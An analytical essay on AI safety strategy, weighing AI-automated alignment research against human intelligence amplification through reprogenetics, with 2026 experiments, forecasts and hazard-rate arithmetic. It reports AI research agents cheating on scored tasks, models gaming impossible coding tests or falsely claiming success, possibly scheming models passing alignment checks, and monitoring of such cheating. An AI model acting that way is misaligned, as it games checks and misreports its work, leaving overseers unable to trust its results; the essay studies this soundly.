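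The mistakes may also be connected, because the same AI will have done all the research. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its next model is scheming. It has ten papers, each with a result that is twice as likely if the model is honest than if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to 0.1%. But suppose they all rest on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, and a scheming model would produce the same ten results if it were false. The chance of scheming is then about 17%, even though there may be nothing wrong with any single paper.

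The plan also repeats this step each time one AI judges whether the next is aligned. If each judgement has a 5% chance of passing a misaligned system, the chance of getting through ten generations without passing one is about 60%.

### Carlsmith's defence

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), accepts most of these dangers and still thinks that "we have a real shot". He wants to try because alignment may need a lot of very fast thinking, more than people can supply if AI develops quickly. He proposes aiming first for an AI that does alignment research as well as the top human experts, which is a much lower target than a superintelligence that people can trust with everything.

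He would begin with empirical research, where experiments can show that an idea is wrong. This includes testing methods on model organisms, or checking whether a model trained on questions people can judge also does well on questions they can't. People can review this work much as they review other science. Its results might then help them judge conceptual work, such as arguments about how a superintelligence would behave, where there may be no experiment to run.

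Carlsmith replies to Yudkowsky that people need to recognise good experiments, not a finished solution to alignment, and can then use those experiments to build better ways of checking proposals. Human researchers face a version of the same problem, since someone has to judge their proposals too. A critic who thinks AI proposals are impossible to check should be nearly as worried about human ones.

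Bowkis and colleagues would reply that even after a clean experiment, someone must judge how far the result applies to a more powerful system. A reader of Carlsmith's essay raised another problem, which might remain however much effort goes into solving it. Research on AI's abilities eventually faces an objective test, such as whether customers pay for the product, and a company that gets it wrong can try again. Alignment research may have neither advantage, in which case AI will always be better at increasing AI's abilities than at making it safe.

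### Trials on alignment problems

Two experiments in 2026 had AI systems do alignment research from start to finish. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) used a small version of the problem of supervising something smarter than oneself. A weak model taught a stronger one, and the score measured how far the training raised the stronger model from the weak model's performance (0%) to its own best possible performance (100%). Two human researchers spent seven days on four promising methods and scored 23%. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and scored 97%. The whole effort cost about $18,000.

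The best method also worked on new sets of problems, recovering 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second-best method made coding performance worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its real training system, it produced no statistically significant improvement. Some of the copies also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the strong model pick that answer.

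In the broader trial from August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 ten common faults to fix in small models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each fault, five copies worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tried each one for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the results, and one of the tests was never shown to the copies.

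The best methods closed between 26% (for flattery) and 96% (for exploiting loopholes in a task) of the gap to a perfect score. They also reduced all ten faults on the hidden test and in larger models. For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. On deception, their ideas closed 20% of the gap on average, while Claude's best methods closed 85%. Claude cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150. This shows that cheap trial and error can beat experienced judgement when there is a score to aim at. It doesn't show that Claude has better ideas, because Claude made more than 150 attempts and the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score.

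Chen and colleagues also had the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had missed most of its alignment training. Anthropic reports that Sonnet closed 65% of the gap in 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released version. This is the closest anyone has come to the roadmap's central step, in which one AI aligns a stronger one, and it went much better than the April attempt on a real product. But the score covers only the ten faults, and nobody tested whether the improvement would last through the long reinforcement learning that Hubinger worries about most.

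A monitor found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 records of the AI researchers' work. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most cases, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but warns that later models might not.

Chen and colleagues say they chose these faults partly because fixes can be checked with an objective test. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI can do alignment research where people already know how to measure success, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's objection. Anthropic drew a similar lesson from the April trial, that designing tests an AI can't pass in unintended ways is replacing idea generation as the main difficulty.

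### How much research AI already leads

Evidence about AI research in general is stronger. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) describes how the company tracks the share of the work that AI does. It estimates that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the AI's part in it on a six-level scale. A task counted as "led" if the AI did most of it from broad instructions while people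 supervised. Claude did no kind of task entirely on its own, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work. The 26% figure relies on Claude's ratings of its own work, and it doesn't show how much of the alignment research Claude led.

Claude is also getting better at deciding what to do next, which is much of day-to-day research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal Anthropic experiment that looked at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude chose the same next step as the human researcher 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

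Staff from METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic that autumn to judge the overall effect. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

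These results make the first condition much more likely than it looked in 2023. They also make the time condition less likely, because the same ability speeds up the research that alignment has to keep up with. They provide little evidence about whether people can trust the answers, since METR's estimate is about well-specified tasks, where people can measure success. A researcher who is excellent at raising a score will also be excellent at raising a misleading one. Bowkis and colleagues report that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time. People caught those cases because they knew the tasks were impossible, which nobody knows about an open problem in alignment.

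People also see very little of the work directly. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week and pass about 50 of them to human reviewers.

### Telling an out from an assumption

A good test of whether this bet is a comfortable improbability is whether the people making it could discover that it was failing, and whether they have decided what they would do then. Hoping for help that doesn't exist yet isn't enough to make it one, because everyone who makes the bet does that.

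Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments that could reveal failure. One team could have an AI hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, with its own AI helpers, tries to find them. Researchers could also give an AI problems that people solved after its training data ends, or have non-experts use AI to judge work that experts can grade. A company could announce in advance how many errors its reviewers may miss before it refuses to hand alignment research over to AI. Failing these tests badly would be a clear reason to stop, though passing them wouldn't prove much about mistakes that nobody thought to plant.

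The roadmap mostly meets this standard. It sets out what to do if its methods fail, and one option is for the company to stop and let rivals overtake it while it concentrates on safety. The roadmap acknowledges that company leaders would probably refuse to do this. A company is relying on a comfortable improbability if it keeps racing because it expects future systems to solve alignment, and names no result that would change its mind.

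The roadmap includes an option between these two, in which a desperate company might drop its safeguards early, hope that its systems aren't scheming, and put all the resources this saves into preparing the handover. Greenblatt and his co-author call this a "non-insane bet we could make to 'play to our outs'". Suppose that a company keeping its safeguards has a 20% chance of a good handover if its systems are honest and 5% if they are scheming. Without safeguards, the chances are 30% and zero. Dropping them is then better if the systems are more than one-third likely to be honest. If that likelihood is 50%, dropping them raises the overall chance of a good handover from 12.5% to 15%, but if it is 25%, the chance falls from 8.75% to 7.5%. The danger is that the company will settle on 50% because it can't see another way to win, as Arnold's players did with their puzzles.

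If the bet is sound, it could add more than almost any other work, since thousands of capable researchers would arrive just when people need them. If it isn't, computing power would be wasted and, worse, a company could release a misaligned system it would otherwise have held back, because a large and persuasive body of research seemed to show that the system was safe. Expecting this help also weakens the case for slowing down in the meantime. Some of the preparation also makes AI more capable in general, because training it to reason well about hard-to-check questions would help with much besides alignment.

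The out would be closing if models stopped revealing their reasoning before researchers had another way to detect cheating, or if reviewers with AI help kept missing planted errors. It would also be closing if AI took over the rest of AI research while people were still doing the alignment work that has no score. The roadmap warns that even a company that catches its systems scheming may keep using them because its rivals haven't stopped.

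## Raising human intelligence and the question of how much time is left

People who bet on automated research expect AI to do most of the thinking that alignment still needs. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, wants people to do it, and works on ways for parents to have children who are much more intelligent than they would otherwise be. Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* (August 2026) argues that people should play to their outs, that outs are scarce, and that human intelligence amplification is one of them. Yudkowsky and Soares have a similar hope, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes as "a crack team of genetically engineered supergeniuses".

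One objection is that the supergeniuses would still be children when AGI arrived. Benson-Tilsen accepts that the work will be almost totally useless if AGI comes within 15 years, but still thinks far more people should do it.

### How it would work

Benson-Tilsen favours reprogenetics, which gives parents a choice over some of their future children's genes. Parents who use IVF already have a weak form of this choice. They can get a "polygenic score" for each embryo, which adds up the tiny effects of many genetic variants on intelligence, but they usually have only a few embryos to choose between, so the gain is small.

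A strong form needs laboratory advances that would let scientists grow human eggs and sperm from stem cells and raise the score much further, by selecting cells over several rounds, choosing whole chromosomes or editing many genes. Benson-Tilsen's target is a child with an expected IQ of about 175, which roughly one person in a million has today. The aim is to have many more people like the best living thinkers. Benson-Tilsen doubts that anyone could safely go as far as 220.

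There is stronger evidence that this would raise intelligence than that it would reach the target of five standard deviations. Polygenic scores predict differences in intelligence between siblings, and the effects of genetic variants seem to add together normally up to about two standard deviations above average, an IQ of 130. One critic warned that the effects might not keep adding up, and that side effects could take decades to appear. Benson-Tilsen is still investigating how high an IQ is feasible.

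The children would then need at least 15 to 20 years to grow up. If the technology took 15 years to develop, for example, the first of them might be doing important research around year 40.

Enhancing adults would avoid that wait, and Benson-Tilsen would probably join a project to do it if there were one on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Without one, Benson-Tilsen expects adult enhancement to take decades. Billions of living people already provide data on which genes matter, but someone who tests a brain implant or a drug may wait a year for a single data point. Adult brains are also less flexible and harder to reach. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, someone who co-wrote a well-known proposal to edit adults' genes called the proposal "very overly optimistic".

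### Why choose this over alignment research

Benson-Tilsen thinks alignment lacks deep insight, which money can't buy, and that solving it within 15 years might be like the ancient Greeks trying to reach the moon in that time. More brilliant people might solve it. If they couldn't, they might find a way to keep a ban on AGI in force, or cure diseases and so weaken the case for building AGI. Because such people could help in so many ways, raising human intelligence resembles the general preparation that Yudkowsky recommended in 2022.

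The field is also tiny. Benson-Tilsen asks whether readers would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety or the third working on amplification. If an extra worker's value were inversely proportional to the number of people in the field, the third person would add 1,000 times as much as the 3,000th on an equally important problem. This overstates the advantage of amplification, because many biologists already work on stem cells, fertility and genetics for other reasons. Their work makes the technology more likely to arrive, but it also means that one more person would speed it up less.

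### The hazard-rate calculation

A hazard rate is the chance that something happens in a given year if it hasn't happened already. Suppose that AGI has a hazard rate of 5%, that its arrival means extinction, and that enhanced people permanently end the danger in year 40. Humanity survives if AGI hasn't arrived by year 40, which has a probability of 0.95⁴⁰, or 12.9%. If enhanced people don't end the danger until year 50, the probability is 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%. Ending the danger ten years sooner therefore raises the chance of survival by 5.2 percentage points, which is the chance that AGI would have arrived in those ten years.

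The first two rows of the table use Benson-Tilsen's hazard rates. The other two show the results if the danger is concentrated in the near future.

| Chance that AGI arrives each year | Chance of reaching year 40 without AGI | Gain from ending the danger in year 40 instead of year 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 12.9% | 5.2 points |
| 10% | 1.5% | 1.0 point |
| 20% for 15 years, then 5% | 1.0% | 0.4 points |
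| 50% in the first year, then 5% | 6.8% | 2.7 points |

If AGI has a 20% chance of arriving each year for 15 years, humanity has only a 3.5% chance of getting through those years without it, which leaves amplification little chance to help. A 50% chance that AGI arrives next year weakens the case for amplification much less, as long as the chance then drops to 5% a year. The value of amplification therefore depends mostly on how likely AGI is to arrive in the 2030s if it doesn't arrive in the next year or two.

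The calculation also assumes that enhanced people will succeed and that AGI would otherwise kill everyone. If each assumption has only a 50% chance of being true, the 5.2 points fall to 1.3. Few projects could bring the technology forward by ten years. Moving success from year 50 to year 49 adds 0.4 points at a 5% rate, or 0.1 after the same discounts. That would still be a large benefit from a small field, since 0.1% of the present population is about eight million people.

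The case also assumes that nothing else ends the danger first and that enhanced people don't make AGI arrive sooner. Benson-Tilsen's *New cause area*, a shorter version of the case, estimates the benefit of a ten-year acceleration at "like a percentage point or something" and acknowledges that some assumptions in the detailed model are questionable.

### How soon AGI might arrive

Benson-Tilsen thinks nobody should be more than about 80% confident that AGI will arrive within 15 years. Benson-Tilsen argues that today's AI systems got most of their abilities by copying skills that people had developed and recorded, and that they need far more examples than a person to learn something and are worse at forming useful new concepts. They speed up coding, but Benson-Tilsen doubts that slow coding holds back the most important research.

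A reader replied with a list of advances since 2023 and pointed out that AI systems were now discovering new theorems. Benson-Tilsen answered that the argument had never involved doubts about theorem proving. That position is consistent, but it makes the argument harder to test, because finding a new theorem looks a lot like the original thinking that AI supposedly lacks.

The forecast timelines then became much shorter. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the AI Futures Project's timelines had hardly changed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use METR's assessment of Anthropic from that autumn to calculate that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%.

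The November update reports that its whole team now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. This means an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The team also sees a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their simple extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027. They published quickly and hadn't worked out why their earlier model was so wrong.

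In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 slightly below 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the normal expectation. He also reports that Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months.

These forecasts don't refute Benson-Tilsen, because they assume that more progress of the present kind will lead to an AI that can replace researchers. Benson-Tilsen thinks such an AI may require ideas nobody has had yet. But METR's estimate is of how fast models are improving, so it is evidence that AI now helps with more than coding. It is weaker evidence about whether AI can form new concepts, since it concerns well-specified tasks.

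Funders have told Benson-Tilsen that AGI is coming too soon for reprogenetics to matter. If they mean a 90% chance within 20 years, they should value the work about a sixth as much as someone who puts that chance at 40%, assuming the two agree about what happens afterwards. That is a large reduction, but a project in a neglected field might still be worth funding.

### What a halt is for

Benson-Tilsen considers a halt to AGI development a top priority, but asks what people would do with the extra time. Without a longer-term solution, a halt holds off the danger only for as long as people can maintain it.

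Suppose AGI has a 20% chance of arriving each year without a halt and a 2% chance with one. Without a halt, the chance of reaching year 40 without AGI is about 0.01%, so amplification that takes that long is almost useless. With a halt and no other solution, the chance of avoiding AGI is 45% at year 40, but it falls to 13% by year 100 and keeps falling. If enhanced people end the danger in year 40 of a halt, the chance stays at 45%.

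Benson-Tilsen adds that if there is only one long-term out, reaching it a year sooner is worth as much as making the halt last a year longer. This is exactly true if the halt is perfectly secure while it lasts and would otherwise end before the enhanced people were ready. If the halt would last long enough anyway, extending it a year gains nothing, but having the enhanced people ready a year sooner still avoids a year of risk.

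If AGI would otherwise arrive soon, amplification needs a halt, but a halt could be useful on its own. People could use the time for ordinary alignment research or, as in *AI 2040*, to build AI systems that they can trust to help. Benson-Tilsen's claim holds only for someone who thinks those alternatives will fail.

Many people would also die during the wait. Most people who are now 50, for example, won't live another 40 years. Bostrom points out that everyone alive is already on course to die, many of them soon, and that superintelligence might save some of them.

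### Whether smarter people would be safer

In the discussion of *AI 2040*, a reader asked Kokotajlo why the scenario's version of a long halt left out human enhancement. He replied that enhancement was one of several ways the world could become better prepared, along with better public debate and reliable lie detectors, but that it could also make things worse, because enhanced people might race to build superintelligence and get there sooner. He pointed out that many of the people racing today, at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are already highly intelligent.

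The reader expected most enhanced people to want to stop the few who raced, and appealed to the reversal test, which Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) sets out. The argument is that making everyone less intelligent wouldn't reduce the danger, and it would be a strange coincidence if people's present intelligence were the safest level, so making people more intelligent would probably reduce the danger. The first premise is the weak one, because a less intelligent humanity might never have built AGI.

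Benson-Tilsen also makes the better argument that extra insight should help safety more than it helps the race, because people trying to build AGI can fail many times and learn from each attempt, while people trying to make it safe may get only one try. Smarter developers may also find the danger harder to ignore. But the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" understood the danger and still hadn't stopped.

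A modest amount of racing could cancel nearly all of the benefit. Suppose enhanced people would end the danger in year 40, and something else would end it in year 50 without them. If they also raise the annual chance that AGI arrives from 5% to 8% for the 15 years before year 40, humanity's chance of survival is 7.9%, compared with 7.7% without them. If the annual chance stayed at 5%, they would add 5.2 points.

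Kokotajlo's other objection was slow uptake. He thought that raising the whole population's IQ by three standard deviations would take at least 40 years even if everything moved extremely fast, because most people would want to see how the first children turned out. This is a strong reply to the reader, who had imagined everyone becoming smarter, but a weaker one to Benson-Tilsen, who wants many more people at the very top. To have ten times as many people as clever as today's 10,000 cleverest, the world would need another 90,000. Even if only one enhanced child in ten reached that level, that would take 900,000 enhanced children, about 0.07% of the world's births over a decade. Benson-Tilsen would still like wide uptake, because nobody knows how to select for wisdom or persistence, and some of the children would have to get those traits by luck.

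In *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025), Beren Millidge objects that greatly enhanced humans, with IQs in the 300s, would be harder to align than AI. In a passage quoted in *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, he says the only advantage for alignment is that such people would arrive much later, probably near the end of the century. Benson-Tilsen replied to similar worries that the children would differ little from other people and would grow up in many different families and places. This answers the objection for the first generation. But Benson-Tilsen also hopes that this generation might develop stronger forms of enhancement, which could lead to the people Millidge fears.

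### Ethical objections

Some critics object that children can't consent to having their genes chosen. Benson-Tilsen replies that parents already make many choices for children who can't consent, and that clinics should ask the children for their views once they are old enough. Other critics point to the history of eugenics. Benson-Tilsen says eugenics let authorities decide which traits were good, whereas reprogenetics would let parents choose for their own child's benefit. A participant in the discussion of *New cause area* answered that the inventors of a technology don't control how governments use it. Benson-Tilsen gives a plausible example, an authoritarian state that makes parents select for obedience.

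Another participant thought that merely promoting the idea would damage the effective altruism movement's work in poorer countries and drive away people whose communities had suffered under eugenics. That harm could occur even if AGI arrived too soon for the technology to matter.

Benson-Tilsen is also uneasy about treating children as a means of saving the world, and wants society to judge reprogenetics by whether it is good for the children. Society might then allow it only for preventing disease. Benson-Tilsen's rough figures for public opinion are 45% in favour and 55% against using it to prevent disease, and 30% in favour and 70% against using it to raise intelligence.

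This out would become less likely to work if scientists couldn't produce healthy eggs and sperm from stem cells, if polygenic scores stopped predicting intelligence at the high end, or if most countries banned selection for it. Success in the laboratory wouldn't help if AGI looked certain to arrive before the children could grow up.

### Planning for early or late arrival

Other people working on AI risk face a milder version of the same choice. One person's effort may matter more if AGI arrives early than if it arrives late, because few people will have worked on the problem by then and they will have had little time.

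Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) gives reasons for acting both sooner and later. People see distant threats poorly, so someone who does specialised research decades ahead may pick the wrong problem, or do work that others would have done anyway. Ord thought such research could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same work done later, while recruiting people or finding a better direction could be worth ten times as much if done early. He relied on a survey in which the median expert expected roughly human-level AI by 2040. Someone who expects it in 2027 has almost no time to make use of new recruits.

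Ord also noted that some work has to happen in sequence, as when builders finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. Amplification is an extreme case, because more money can't make a child grow up in two years. Amplification also partly avoids the problem of poor foresight, because exceptionally intelligent people would be useful even if the main danger turned out to be something other than expected.

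*Report allocating risk mitigation across time*, from the Future of Humanity Institute, argues for prioritizing risks that might come early, other things being equal, because more people will work on the later ones. Suppose 1,000 people will have worked on AI risk if AGI comes early and 10,000 if it comes late, and the value of one more person is inversely proportional to those numbers. An extra person then does ten times as much good if AGI comes early, and should plan for that even if it is only 10% likely. But this assumes a person can achieve as much in a short time as in a long one. Benson-Tilsen thinks there are few outs if AGI is five years away, unless alignment is easy.

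*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, examines leverage in more detail by comparing worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It also considers how good the future would be if people avoided a takeover, which the gain formula leaves out. Forethought roughly estimates that this future would be 30–50% more valuable with automation in 2035 than in 2027, when a few people would be more likely to seize extreme power. It would also be 55–90% more valuable than with automation in 2045, when authoritarian governments would probably have more influence.

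Suppose someone sees a 50% chance of advanced AI arriving in 2027 and a 25% chance of it arriving in 2035, and considers the 2035 future 40% more valuable. They should plan for 2027 unless the same effort would reduce the risk of AI takeover at least 1.43 times as much in 2035. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately will often do more good by planning for 2027. Funders may do better by planning for 2035, because it is hard to spend billions of dollars well in a year. The effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year, and eight more years at that rate would make it two to six times as large. Forethought favours planning for arrival dates more than ten years away mainly for work to improve the future if there is no takeover. Amplifying human intelligence would achieve nothing if AI arrives in two to ten years, the timelines on which Forethought thinks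 effort does most to prevent takeover.

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, considers what AI companies should do if AI could replace their top researchers by 2027. He begins with measures he thinks any adequate plan needs, which companies could start on immediately. Companies should try to keep AI systems reasoning in a form that people can read and that reflects how the systems reach their answers, and use monitoring as another line of defence. The main goal is that the first AI to speed up alignment research significantly isn't scheming. One reader objected that the plan assumed governments would stay out, and that people who expected more from governments would plan quite differently.

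Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it would take too long should AGI arrive in 2027, or if it has no fallback should AGI arrive later. One person can rarely prepare for both cases, but a field can. Ord's *Broad Timelines* similarly argues that nobody can predict the arrival date precisely and that people should treat their work as a shared portfolio. In such a portfolio, work meant for a late arrival can often wait until people know whether AGI has come early, unless waiting would delay the result.

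If everyone working on intelligence amplification spent two years helping to prepare for an early arrival of AGI, and the enhanced people were ready in year 42 instead of year 40, the chance of their being ready before AGI would fall by 1.3 percentage points at a 5% annual hazard rate. If the rate is 20% for 15 years and 5% afterwards, the chance would fall by only 0.1 points. Even then, stopping the amplification work would be worthwhile only if a handful of people who know about genetics could lower the risk from early AGI by more than 0.1 points, in a field where thousands already work.
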